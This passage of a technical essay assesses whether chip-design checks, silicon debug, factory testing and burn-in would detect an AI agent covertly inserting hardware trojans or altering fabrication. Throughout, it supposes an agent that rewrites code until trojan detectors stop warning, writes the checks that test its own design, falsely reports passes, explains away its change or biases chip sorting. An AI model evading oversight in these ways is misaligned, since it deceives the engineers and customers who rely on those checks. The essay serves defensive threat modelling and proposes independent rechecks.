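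An addition to the RTL is harder to catch, because the equivalence checker treats the RTL as correct and would report an error if synthesis left the addition out. Simulation could catch it, but only if a test happened to produce the rare condition that triggers it and the reference model lacked the addition. Property checking has a better chance, provided someone thinks to write an assertion that no program can read another customer's memory. The engineer who writes the assertion need not have seen the addition. If the tool can complete the search, it will return a counterexample that includes the trigger.

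Researchers have also tried to find hidden logic without a reference design, by looking for parts that rarely or never affect an output. *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, cites both detection methods of this kind and attacks that evade them. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (2010) flagged logic that had no effect during any of the design's own tests, and a year later *Defeating UCI* described malicious circuits that the method missed. FANCI and VeriTrust introduced more general measures in 2013, and *DeTrust* evaded both in 2014. These tools are worth running because they will catch careless additions. But a clean result is weak evidence that a designer who knows how the tool works has hidden nothing, and an agent that can run the tool could keep revising its code until the warnings stop.

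The specification is the hardest entry point to defend. If an agent drafting it lists the override as a diagnostic mode, engineers will build the override into the RTL, the testbench will confirm that it works, and the assertion about memory will include an exception for it. Later comparisons can't find a discrepancy, because every later file derives from the specification. Only someone who compared the specification with what the company originally wanted would notice, and a large chip's specification can run to thousands of pages. Research on trojans seldom covers this case. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, treats the design's owner as trusted and explicitly excludes security flaws in the specification. That is reasonable if the danger comes from suppliers, but it leaves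 out an agent that works for the owner.

### The case for deterministic engines

The sceptic has a good argument here, because a conventional program checks whatever the agent proposes. A solver or a layout extractor gives the same answer to the same files whoever runs it, so a language model can't get a false proof accepted through persuasion, as it might get a tired engineer to accept a bad explanation. Agents do generally work under such checks. Liu and colleagues surveyed 115 research systems for agentic chip design. Of the 63 that start from a specification or other material written by people, 52 report the result of a compiler, simulator, formal engine or similar checker.

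Borza told Semiconductor Engineering that nobody could completely rule out corruption of AI design tools, but that there was "a high probability it will be detected". He was talking mainly about reinforcement-learning tools, which the article described as closer to a tool than to an autonomous system, and about the tight control of their training data. His assessment may not apply to agents that write RTL. In the same article, Dan Yu of Siemens said people should verify the work of machine-learning tools just as they verified chips before AI, with a human deciding whether the quality was good enough.

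A design team can get stronger evidence by rechecking the design with a rival vendor's tools. Netlists and layouts use standard file formats, so a company that synthesises its design with Synopsys software can check equivalence with Cadence's Conformal and run LVS with Siemens' Calibre. Foundries usually supply the rule files for an advanced process in versions for more than one vendor. An agent that had interfered with the first vendor's run, or had reported a pass for a check that never ran, would then also need access to the second vendor's run.

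The second run must use the exact files that go to the factory, because a pass applies only to the version the tool read. Liu and colleagues therefore treat records of origin and version as part of the evidence. An engineer can confirm whether the checked and shipped files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes.

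Together these measures should make it very difficult for an agent to slip our example into a netlist or layout. They protect much less against an addition to the RTL. If two uncompromised equivalence checkers from rival companies receive the same altered RTL, both will correctly report that the netlist matches it.

### When agents also write the checks

A deterministic engine checks what its input files specify, and agents now write many of those files. According to vendor documents summarised by Liu and colleagues, the agents from Synopsys and Cadence generate both testbenches and RTL, while Siemens' Questa One agents plan the verification and help with RTL sign-off. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) reports that researchers have also asked language models to write the specification itself. The models could also supply a hidden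 flaw, since researchers found that AI systems such as ChatGPT make such flaws easier to insert into chip designs, according to NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws*.

If one agent wrote both the memory override and the testbench, a simulator working correctly would still find no mismatch, because it would compare the design with expected answers that the agent had supplied. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Liu and colleagues warn that when one model interprets a specification and writes both the design and its checks, the same omission can appear in both, so the files agree even though they are wrong. A proof has the same weakness, because it shows only that the design satisfies the assertions the model wrote, and can't reveal that the model left out a requirement.

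Agents can also write the rules that other engines apply. DRC-Coder, one of the systems in the survey, turns written design rules into a program that checks for violations. It matched the reference results perfectly on a set of rules for standard cells, but if such a program omitted a rule, its report would not show the omission. LLM4SDC writes timing constraints, including the list of "false paths" that the timing analyser should ignore because no real signal uses them. Its syntax was almost always right, but its accuracy on false paths was only 0.67. If the list wrongly includes a path that matters, the analyser will skip it and can still report a clean result.

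Self-checking helps with ordinary mistakes. CorrectBench, another of the surveyed systems, has a language model validate and correct its own testbenches. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, this raised the share of testbenches that passed the evaluation from 33% to 70%, and current models would probably do better. But Liu and colleagues point out that neither this loop nor a vote among several agents provides an independently written description of how the design should behave. For catching covert steering, that independence matters more than accuracy, because an agent that wanted the override would have no reason to correct it.

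Only two of the 63 systems that start from human-written material are reported to receive an explicit reference, such as an existing testbench or a trusted model. None of the 11 systems that write assertions, testbenches, constraints or rule checks is reported to receive one. Most of these systems are research prototypes, so the figures don't describe commercial practice. An established chip company has testbenches and reference models from earlier products that its engineers know well. The figures do show what an agentic workflow looks like if nobody deliberately adds an independent reference. Liu and colleagues name three possible references: tests hidden from the agent, properties written by people, and trusted models of correct behaviour. Each works only if the design agent can't edit it, and hidden tests must also be kept out of the feedback the agent receives.

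### After the file leaves the designer

The customer's checks end at sign-off, before the foundry corrects the shapes for printing. The foundry may repeat the design rule check (DRC) when the file arrives, but that wouldn't reveal an addition that follows the rules.

Before making the masks, a foundry commonly lets the customer inspect the prepared data in a viewer to confirm that the foundry has the right version, that each layer is present and that everything is in the right place. The review is good at catching clerical errors, but it doesn't normally include the corrected shapes on advanced processes or give the customer a file on which to run LVS. The customer may not have seen the whole layout beforehand either, because the supplier of a licensed block sometimes provides only an outline with connection points, and the foundry merges in the contents after tape-out. In that case, the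 customer's LVS checks the wiring only up to the edge of the block.

The foundry compares the corrected data with the layout, and the mask with the corrected data. Each comparison should flag our addition if it was inserted between the two things compared. If the addition is already in the layout when the foundry starts its corrections, it becomes part of the foundry's reference, so neither comparison should flag it. An agent that handles mask synthesis might also both prepare the data and assess whether the result is acceptable.

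Since the customer can't easily check what happens next, researchers have tried packing the layout so tightly that extra components don't fit and extra wires can't reach anything important. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) explains why this might work. An attacker at the foundry can't enlarge the chip without the customer noticing, and moving existing circuitry aside risks breaking its timing and delaying production, which usually takes about three months. The attacker therefore needs empty sites for the new components, a route between them and access to the wire they are meant to influence. Trippel and colleagues measured this space and access in more than 60 layouts of a processor and two accelerators, and found that some of the proposed defences were ineffective. The better ones still left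 between tens and thousands of ways to fit a given trojan.

Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, put the idea to a harder test. Four competing blue teams, totalling 23 chip designers, had to find and close the openings in a set of layouts. A red team of three specialists tried to insert trojans despite these defences. The study grew out of a 2023 contest, which first scored each layout by the space and wiring capacity it left free and then, in the final round, by what happened when the organisers inserted trojans. The test cases were six cryptographic circuits, including the AES cipher and the SHA-256 hash function, in a 7-nanometre technology. According to the study's released documentation, the organisers used Cadence's commercial layout and equivalence-checking software.

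The rules kept the exercise close to real design work. A defended layout could have no timing or design-rule violations, so the teams couldn't cram in components until the chip stopped working. The organisers also barred both sides from easy moves with filler and spare cells, which designers leave in a layout to fill gaps or allow late repairs.

The blue teams showed that designers can optimise a layout heavily against trojan insertion and still satisfy the rules for a working chip. The red team responded with several trojans and new techniques for inserting them, and even the highly optimised layouts still had at least some exploitable weaknesses. *SALSy* (2023) showed that a hardened layout can also be manufactured, by hardening one for a commercial process and producing the chip. The hardening modestly increased power consumption.

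All this work examines whether an addition fits, not whether a check would find it. The contest used an open 7-nanometre research library rather than a foundry's production process, and an AI accelerator is far larger than a cipher circuit, so the results may not carry over exactly. Still, a defence that failed to close every opening in a small circuit is unlikely to close them all in a chip with billions of transistors. A packed layout makes a late addition harder, but the customer still needs to compare the design with what the factory made. An altered layout file would probably fail LVS against the original netlist, if anyone could obtain the file and run the check. The alternative is to photograph the finished chip and compare it with the layout, as *Red Team vs. Blue Team* did for four older technologies.

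### What independent rechecking would cost

Rechecking takes the least work where a sound reference already exists. A company that repeats the equivalence, LVS and DRC runs with a rival vendor's tools needs a second set of licences, engineers who can set the tools up, and computing time that may run to days for a large chip. Licence prices are private, but many large design companies already use software from more than one vendor. False alarms create less obvious work, because two tools may interpret the same file slightly differently, and somebody has to go through the harmless differences shortly before tape-out, when the schedule is tightest. If the company gives that job to the agent that produced the design, it loses much of the benefit of rechecking.

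An independent check of the RTL takes far more work, because somebody has to create the reference. In the fullest version, a second team writes its own implementation without ever seeing the first. Synopsys's baseline for going from specification to verified RTL is four to six months of team effort, which gives a rough idea of the work needed for one design or block. Few companies would fund a second implementation of a whole accelerator.

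An option that takes less work is to have people write assertions only for the few functions whose corruption would matter most, such as memory protection, debugging access and the controls that switch the chip off. Because the solver covers all inputs, a few dozen well-chosen assertions could expose the memory override in our example. They would miss a change in any part of the chip that nobody had thought to protect.

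The main obstacle to checking the mask data is access rather than money. An outside checker would need the corrected shapes, which can fill terabytes, and the foundry's model of how those shapes print. Without the model, nobody can tell whether an odd-looking shape is a correction or an addition. The foundry guards both as process secrets and would probably refuse to share them. An auditor could make the comparison inside the foundry without taking the data away, but the customer would then have to trust both the auditor and the computers the foundry provided.

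## Silicon debug of the first chips

When the first wafers come back from the foundry, engineers can run the circuit itself instead of a description of it. They run real software at full speed and investigate any strange behavior. The designers' earlier checks ended at sign-off, so this is also their first chance to notice a change made in the masks or the factory. However, they can observe very little of what is happening inside a finished chip.

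### Bringing up a chip

According to *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017), engineers usually begin by mounting the chip on a special board and switching off as much as they can, including power management, security features and the normal boot software, until the chip powers on reliably. This typically takes a few days to a week. They then restore the features step by step, which can take several more weeks. If the chip doesn't power on at all, its debugging circuitry usually doesn't work either, so the engineers have almost no information about the cause.

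Once the chip is stable, engineers run tests aimed at particular features, along with random instruction tests. For the random tests, a generator writes long streams of valid but arbitrary instructions, which produce combinations that no engineer would think of. Engineers can check the results by running the same stream on a simulator that computes what each instruction should do. The simulator is far too slow to keep up with real chips, so many tests check their own results instead, for example by calculating the same quantity in two different ways. Running the same calculation twice is a weaker check, because a hidden circuit that responds to particular inputs would corrupt both runs identically.

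The simulator's accuracy also depends on the people or agents who wrote it. *SimFuzz* (2026), a method for generating processor tests, found 14 new bugs in open-source processors and their reference models. Two of the processors it tested had been in development for more than a decade. One encryption instruction was faulty in both the XiangShan processor and the NEMU simulator. Checking a processor against the written specification can expose errors that a flawed reference model would hide. *VSpector* (2026) did this for open-source processors and found 73 bugs, 42 of them new. One bug caused an instruction to write to memory while reporting that the write had failed.

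Engineers also repeat a test at many combinations of voltage and clock frequency and plot where it passes. A slow signal path tends to fail at low voltage or high frequency, while a logic error usually fails everywhere. An addition that slowed an important path could therefore shift the boundary between passing and failing. That shift is more likely to look suspicious if somebody made the addition after sign-off, because the chip might then be slower than predicted, although normal manufacturing variation could explain a small difference. If the addition was already in the RTL, the timing analysis included it, and the chip will be as fast as predicted.

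To see inside the chip, engineers use trace buffers and scan dumps. A trace buffer is a small on-chip memory that records selected internal signals while software runs. For a scan dump, engineers stop the clock and shift the contents of the chip's storage cells out through the factory-test wiring. A scan dump shows much more of the chip than a trace buffer does, but only at a single moment. To find out how the chip got into that state, engineers run the test again and stop it slightly earlier, which works only if the failure repeats in the same way.

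### Speed and visibility

Mishra and colleagues give rough figures for what engineers gain and lose when they move from simulation to silicon.

| Where the design runs | Speed | Internal signals visible in one run |
|---|---|---|
| RTL simulator | About a billionth of the finished chip's | Virtually all |
| FPGA or emulator | 100 to 1,000 times the simulator's | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| Finished chip | Full speed | About a hundred |

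A simulation running at a billionth of the chip's speed would take about 32 years to cover one second of the chip's operation. Running the real chip lets a tester try a billion times as many patterns in the same time, which, by the earlier calculation for random patterns, is enough to reach trigger conditions about 30 bits longer. A hundred chips running for 90 days at two gigahertz complete about 1.6 × 10^18 clock cycles. If every cycle tried a new random pattern, they would have roughly an 8% chance of meeting a particular 64-bit condition.

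The loss of visibility makes the effect harder to notice and explain. As with the factory-test circuitry, designers decide before tape-out which signals the debugging circuitry can reach, and they can't add others without making a new version of the chip.

An error may also not surface until millions or billions of cycles after it occurs, according to *E-QED* (2017), a paper on locating electrical faults. By then the trace buffer has usually overwritten the relevant record. Tests that check intermediate results more often can shorten the delay. Even a complete recording of the chosen signals may be ambiguous. *A Post-Silicon Trace Analysis Approach for System-on-Chip Protocol Debug* (2020) notes that an earlier method of reconstructing events could produce hundreds or thousands of histories consistent with one partial trace. *A Communication-Centric Observability Selection for Post-Silicon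 System-on-Chip Integration Debug* (2019) puts post-silicon debug at more than half the total cost of validating a design, which is unsurprising given these difficulties.

All these tools help engineers explain a failure they have already noticed. If a hidden circuit copied data without disturbing any result, the engineers would have no failure to investigate.

### Chasing unexplained behaviour

Engineers investigate poor performance as well as wrong answers. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (Al-Otoom, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance bugs that got past simulation during the development of Ampere's server processors. In the first generation, the branch predictor, which guesses which instructions will come next, was less accurate than expected on workloads that relied heavily on the operating system. A wrong guess slows a program but doesn't change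 its results. Engineers still traced the problem to logic that mishandled addresses in the upper part of memory, where operating-system code often runs.

The same generation had a fault in a prefetcher, a unit that fetches data before a program needs it. The prefetcher could stay off after the chip moved between its secure and non-secure modes, and again the only symptom was lost speed. Before manufacture, the functional tests had not checked performance features across the mode change, and the performance tests had not included the change.

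An addition that noticeably slowed a chip or increased its power use would prompt the same kind of search. Ampere compares its designs with a software model of their performance. The model's forecasts for SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of benchmark programs, consistently come within 5% of the finished hardware's results, so a 1% slowdown would be well within that margin. In simulation, the team aims for 90% of its tests to come within 10% of the model. Al-Otoom and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't reveal a bug that the model and the design share.

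A much more sensitive test runs the same design with one feature on and then off. Ampere does this in simulation with clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip and should not affect performance. When 500 short program samples showed differences, engineers could search through hundreds of on-off settings to find the part responsible. They traced the problem to a cache circuit that was responding to a power-saving signal when it should have been checking which requests were ready. Such a test can reveal a tiny effect, but it needs a switch for the feature. A hidden circuit is unlikely to have a documented switch, and while dormant it might not affect either run.

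### How often the first chip is wrong

If the first manufactured version of a chip isn't fit for production, the company corrects the design and makes another version, called a respin. *Intel Releases Pentium Errata List* (1995) explains that designers can often fix a bug by changing only one or two metal layers, which in effect rewires the existing transistors.

Most custom chips now need a respin. Only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the survey reached 320 people on such projects, so 5% is only about 16 people. The figure was 32% in 2020, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and 24% in 2022. These earlier figures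 are not directly comparable with the recent ones, because the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. The 2024 and 2026 rounds recruited participants the same way, so the fall between them is better evidence of a decline.

SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the leading causes of respins in the 2022 round as, in order, logic or functional errors, analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. Logic and functional errors remain a major cause in the 2026 results, alongside firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Siemens warns against blaming the decline in first-silicon success on any one of them. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in 2024 was especially sharp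 among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies. OpenAI is new to chip design, so it resembles that group more than it resembles Intel or Nvidia.

These figures partly support the sceptic, because they suggest that teams routinely find faults in silicon that the design-file checks passed. But they also show how much those checks miss. Frequent respins also mean that the version a company sells is usually not the one its engineers examined first. They have to test the new version too, since a covert change could enter along with the corrections. And because silicon debug uses early samples, it would miss a change present only in some later wafers.

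### Bugs that reached customers

The survey can't show how many faults engineers failed to find before production, but manufacturers' errata lists give a partial answer. Intel defines errata as design defects or errors that may make a processor deviate from its published specifications.

*RemembERR*, a 2022 database, collects every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. The researchers merged entries that described the same bug, which reduced 2,563 entries to 743 distinct bugs for Intel and 385 for AMD. Two people independently classified each bug by what triggers it, the operating conditions it appears in and its visible effects.

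Of these 1,128 bugs, 49% need at least two different types of trigger to occur together. The most frequent triggers are changes to the processor's configuration registers, transitions between power states, and power throttling. A random stream of ordinary instructions may produce few of these events. More than two-thirds of the bugs appear in virtual machines or need System Management Mode, a mode for low-level control of the machine. About half of the bugs needed only one type of trigger and still escaped testing, so testing can miss a bug even when its trigger is simple.

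*ISAAC* (2025), a later paper on processor testing, gives examples from both companies. Under rare internal timing conditions, one AMD processor could fail to raise a debugging alert when it wrote data across the boundary between two blocks of memory. One Intel processor could save the wrong address for a floating-point operation. *ISAAC* notes that such bugs survive even when coverage before manufacture is close to 100%.

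Some of the bugs in *RemembERR* persisted through 11 processor generations, but they may not have stayed hidden that long, because a manufacturer may know about a bug and decide not to fix it. Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errata, and AMD suggested none for 28.1%. Individual cases better show how long a flaw can stay hidden and what it takes to find it.

The best-known example is the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that a long calculation involving prime numbers gave inconsistent results. He spent months ruling out other explanations before tracing the error to the chip. Five entries were missing from the lookup table the processor used for division. The flaw led to a recall that cost $475 million, according to Sarangi's article on processor design errors.

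Intel estimated that the Pentium's division bug affected about one in nine billion random divisions. An early Pentium could do roughly 1.5 million divisions a second, so it could do nine billion in less than two hours. A laboratory that ran random divisions for a day and checked every answer against an independent calculation would almost certainly have found the error. The main obstacle to finding it was therefore checking enough answers against a reliable reference, rather than triggering the bug.

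More recent flaws have been harder to find because programs still produced the right answers. Modern processors start early on the instructions that their branch predictors expect. Intel's processors have a barrier command meant to discard earlier predictions, so that one program can't influence the predictions made for another. In 2024 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich found that several generations of Intel chips could still use old predictions after the command, according to Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method*. The oldest of those chips had been on sale for about three years. Razavi's group later reported another flaw in Intel's prediction circuits, which lets an attacker read other users' data. SciTechDaily reports that it affects all Intel processors since 2018.

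AMD also shipped a flaw in every generation of its Zen processors from Zen 1, which went on sale in 2017, to Zen 5, according to The Hacker News. The flaw allows whoever controls a server to interfere with a customer's virtual machine, even though AMD's security features are meant to prevent this. Ruiyi Zhang and four colleagues reported it at least eight years after the first affected chips appeared.

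An ordinary comparison of program results would probably have missed these later flaws, which researchers found by testing whether a protection held. An AI agent covertly steering chip production could create the same problem by weakening a safeguard without changing the results of normal programs.

### Accidental bugs and deliberate changes

These records allow a rough estimate of how often design bugs escape, but it may not hold for deliberate changes. MIT's *Fuzzing*, a set of lecture slides, cites about 8,000 bugs designed into an early Pentium 4. Sarangi says manufacturers discover tens or hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it. If 100 of those 8,000 bugs had reached customers, the checks would have removed almost 99% of them.

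A covert change could have more than a 1% chance of escaping, because whoever makes it can choose a part of the design that the tests rarely reach. Accidental bugs occur wherever people make mistakes, often in parts that the tests exercise thoroughly. Errata lists show that experienced teams miss bugs triggered by rare combinations of conditions, even when nobody planted them. The lists can't be used to calculate an escape rate, though, because they include only the bugs that somebody found and the manufacturer published.

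A deliberate change could also be easier to find than an accidental bug. A hardware trojan usually needs extra circuitry, which may slow a signal or draw more power, whereas the Pentium's division bug was something missing from the chip. The trojan's maker may also need to trigger it on purpose, which would rule out conditions that are too hard to produce. But a small dormant circuit may have too little effect to give anyone a reason to look.

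Engineers also can't investigate every oddity indefinitely. Mishra and colleagues point out that companies often set a launch date years in advance, and that missing it can cost millions or even billions of dollars. The team needs a working product by then, so if it can avoid a rare problem by disabling a feature or changing the firmware, it may reasonably move on before anyone fully understands the cause.

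AI is also taking over part of this investigation. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* lists debugging and root-cause analysis among AI's leading uses in verification. To keep an agent from explaining away its own change, a company could give unexplained results to people or a separate system not involved in the original design, with direct access to the chip and the raw test data.

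## Factory test, burn-in and reliability qualification

During silicon debug, engineers spend weeks with a small number of early chips. Once they have a version fit to sell, the factory has to test each chip within minutes. By then the company believes the design is right, so the tests check for manufacturing defects that make a chip differ from it. Separate stress tests estimate how long the chips will last. Both kinds of test rely on statistics about accidental faults, and a deliberate change may not follow the same patterns.

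### What every chip goes through

Testing begins on the wafer with basic electrical measurements, such as how much current each chip draws and how much it leaks when idle. A trojan of a few hundred transistors would add only a few billionths to the leakage of a chip with 100 billion, and leakage varies far more than that among healthy chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Identifying Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* describes a finer comparison, which uses on-chip monitors and a model to predict each chip's leakage and flags chips that leak more than predicted. This could expose a fairly large change made to only some chips. If every chip has the change, engineers who fit the model to real chips will treat the extra leakage as normal.

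The scan test comes next. It uses circuitry that engineers added during design to link the chip's storage cells into long chains, so the tester can shift a pattern of ones and zeros in and the result out. Memories and some blocks of logic also have built-in self-test, in which the chip generates its own test patterns and reports only a short signature of the results.

The tester also measures how fast each chip can run and how much power it needs, and the company uses these results to sort the chips into grades for sale. A system that controlled this sorting could send one customer the fastest chips within a grade, and only the sorting and shipping records could reveal the bias.

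Finally, many makers run a system-level test, in which the packaged chip runs real software on a board. This test comes closest to normal use and can reveal faults that appear only when parts of the chip interact at full speed. However, Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *Special Session* that there is no established way to measure how thorough such a test program is. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) also report, in the Google paper *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes.

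### Fault coverage

Scan patterns come from a fault model, which is a simplified account of what can go wrong in a circuit. The stuck-at model supposes that one point in the circuit always has the value 0, or always 1. The transition-delay model supposes that a point changes value too slowly. Software lists every such fault in the netlist and searches for inputs that would make the faulty circuit respond differently from a good one. To find out whether the output of an AND gate is stuck at 0, for example, a pattern must set both inputs to 1, so that a good gate gives 1 and a faulty one gives 0. It must also carry the difference to a storage cell that the tester can read. The usual measure of success is

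fault coverage = faults that the patterns detect ÷ faults on the list.

High fault coverage can still leave many faults untested. Angione and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 million gates. Assuming one possible fault per gate, 99% coverage would leave about 200,000 faults untested in that device, and 10 million in a device with a billion gates. Real fault lists usually contain several faults per gate, so the true numbers would be higher.

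Angione and colleagues also measured coverage on two arithmetic circuits that AI workloads use heavily. They generated scan patterns with a commercial Synopsys tool, then added functional tests, which fed the circuits random inputs.

| Circuit and fault type | Faults listed | Scan coverage | With functional tests | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, stuck-at | 4,959 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
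| Multiplier, delay | 4,827 | 99.42% | 99.42% | 28 |
| Floating-point unit, stuck-at | 71,692 | 98.59% | 99.40% | 430 |
| Floating-point unit, delay | 67,969 | 94.94% | 96.09% | 2,658 |

Coverage fell as the circuit became more complex. Some of the undetected faults in the floating-point unit became active during the functional tests, but their effects never reached an output. More test patterns would detect some of the rest, but they would take more tester memory and time.

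An untested fault is only a place where a defect could hide, and most chips have no defect there. Suppose that defects strike the listed points independently, that a share Y of all chips has no defect anywhere, and that the patterns cover a share T of the points. A chip that passes then has no defect at the untested points with probability Y^(1−T), so the share of passing chips that are faulty is

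1 − Y^(1−T).

With an invented yield of 60% and coverage of 99%, this comes to about 0.5%, or 5,100 faulty chips per million.

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are test escapes, meaning faulty chips that passed every factory test. This is close to the formula's result, though partly by luck, because Google's count includes chips that weakened after delivery. The industry aims for 100 to 500 per million. The estimate still shows that factory tests miss more ordinary defects than the industry intends, even though nobody is trying to hide them.

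### Testing a circuit that isn't on the list

The formula doesn't apply to a hardware trojan, because a trojan is not a random draw from the fault list. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* points out that engineers generate test patterns for the original netlist and for particular kinds of fault. If somebody adds a circuit after sign-off, the fault list has no entry for it, and the software writes no pattern to trigger it. The tester could report 100% coverage of the intended circuit without ever activating the added one.

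A test pattern might still activate it by chance. Angione and colleagues' delay test for the floating-point unit used 1,430 patterns. If those patterns were random, the chance that at least one met a particular 32-bit condition would be about one in three million. Real scan patterns are not random and put the chip into states that normal software never produces, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

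A trojan added to the RTL also appears in the netlist, so the pattern software treats it as part of the product and generates tests to check that it works. The chip would pass if the trojan worked, but might fail if dust had broken the trojan during manufacture.

Scan patterns catch many defects they were not written to catch. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for over 90% of the chips detected with defects that don't depend on timing, the faults the patterns targeted can't explain the detection. The fault models are crude, and the patterns often find real defects by luck. An added circuit could be caught in the same way if it disturbed nearby wires or slowed an important signal. One that stayed dormant and didn't affect the circuitry around it would be much less likely to be caught, since the tester would have no wrong value to record.

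Self-test signatures are also better suited to catching accidental defects than deliberate changes. They are typically 32 bits long, so a random wrong response has only about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the correct signature. That figure assumes random errors, so it is of little use for judging a change chosen by someone who already had the test patterns.

*Two Countermeasures* proposes keeping the test patterns unknown until the chips are made. In one version, the owner programs a secret key into each finished chip, and the key determines the patterns. In the other, a remote system supplies a different set for each test. Both versions would make it much harder for a factory to prepare a change that passes the test, but they wouldn't expose an addition that an agent had made to the RTL, because the simulation that predicts the signature would include the addition too.

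### Burn-in

Burn-in targets defects too slight to fail a test on the first day, such as a thin spot in an insulating layer or a nearly broken wire. The international standards body IEC (2025) describes burn-in as a short form of the high-temperature operating-life test, which makers run for much longer on samples.

Both rely on heat to speed up ageing. For a mechanism that follows the Arrhenius equation, the acceleration factor is

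A = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)],

where the temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the mechanism responds to heat. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 79 times as fast as one at 55 °C. A 24-hour burn-in would then be equivalent to about 79 days of use. It could remove a chip that was going to fail in its first month, but a chip that was going to fail in its third year would pass.

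Burn-in doesn't remove every early failure either. Google sends fewer than 10% of its detected defective chips back to their makers for detailed analysis. Mitra and colleagues attribute 29% of these returned chips to early-life failure despite burn-in, and 28% to gaps in the makers' tests. The makers could not reproduce the fault in 36%. Google returns the chips that seem most worth investigating, so these shares may not hold for all its defective chips.

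### What 231 surviving chips establish

Before selling a new product, a maker stresses a sample of it for much longer. The usual plan comes from JEDEC, an industry standards body. Its *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018) requires 77 chips from each of three production lots to run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more, at no less than the maximum rated voltage, with no failures. The 2009 edition required the same sample, and a 2025 edition has since replaced the 2018 one.

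By the sampling formula given earlier, if none of these 231 chips fails, the maker can be 90% confident that no more than 1% of all chips would fail. That is a weak guarantee for a data centre. If one chip in 200 would fail, the sample would still pass 31% of the time. For a single expensive component, JEDEC also allows a third of the usual sample, and 77 chips without a failure establish only, at the same confidence, that no more than about 3% would fail. A stronger claim requires a much larger sample. In JEDEC's separate test for early failures, a maker needs 9,163 chips with no early failures to demonstrate a rate below 100 per million, at only 60% confidence.

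These limits apply to changes that affect a small share of chips. A change that made every chip wear out within five years should be easy to catch, as long as heat speeds up the wear enough. At an acceleration factor of 79, about 560 hours of testing equal five years of use, so most of the sample would fail before the test ended.

The result depends heavily on the failure mechanism and the temperature of use. JEDEC calculates that 1,000 hours of testing represent nine years of use at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, but only 1.4 years if it is 0.4. Accelerators often run hotter than 55 °C. For a chip that always runs at 85 °C, the same equation gives 1.1 years at 0.7 electronvolts and 5 months at 0.4. Nitza Basoco of test-equipment maker Teradyne told Semiconductor Engineering that chips meant to run at maximum voltage and frequency only in short bursts now do so most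 of the time, in conditions very different from those at qualification.

Raising the voltage makes up some of the difference. A common model multiplies the rate of ageing by exp(γΔV), where ΔV is the extra voltage and γ depends on the mechanism. If γ were 10 per volt, an extra 0.1 volts would make the chip age 2.7 times as fast, and the 1.1 years would become 3. Makers can't raise the voltage much further without causing failures that would never happen in normal use.

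Heat and voltage together make insulating layers break down faster and speed up bias temperature instability, a gradual change in the voltage at which a transistor switches. Heat and current speed up electromigration, in which the current slowly carries metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks. Other mechanisms respond differently. Hot-carrier damage comes from fast-moving electrons that get stuck in a transistor's insulation. JEDEC tests for it separately, at 50 °C or below and on only 32 chips. Stress migration, in which mechanical stress opens gaps in the metal, can slow down if the oven is too hot, so JEDEC warns against storage tests above 180 °C.

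Makers can qualify a family of similar chips together instead of repeating all of this for every product. A redesigned chip within a qualified family may need only one lot instead of three. JEDEC doesn't require new wear-out data for each device unless the supplier makes a change that could affect reliability, in which case the chip must be requalified. That rule works only if the supplier knows about the change.

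JEDEC also counts a chip as failed only if it no longer meets its specification or another limit set for the test, and the maker excludes failures whose cause is unrelated to the test conditions. A chip that leaked data but stayed within those limits would pass.

### Following a small shift through the factory

Suppose an AI controller adjusts an etching step so that some of the chip's wires come out slightly narrower than intended. The wires still work, but at the same current, electromigration damages a narrower wire sooner. Suppose also that the normal variation in wire width has a standard deviation (σ) of 2% of the width.

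The machine's own sensors provide the first chance to detect a covert change. Fault-detection software compares readings such as temperature and gas flow with the values expected for the recipe. This works well for faults such as a stuck valve. But if the controller has changed the recipe and the software takes its expected values from the new version, the readings will match and the software won't flag the change.

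After the step, a measuring tool checks the width of sample features on some of the wafers. The factory plots the results on a control chart. The classic version, the Shewhart chart, signals when a single point falls more than 3σ from the target. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up small deviations. For upward shifts it keeps a running total

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + y_i − ½),

where y_i is the latest deviation from the target in units of σ. The chart signals when the total exceeds 5, and a second total does the same for downward shifts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of measurements before each chart signals.

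| Size of shift | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
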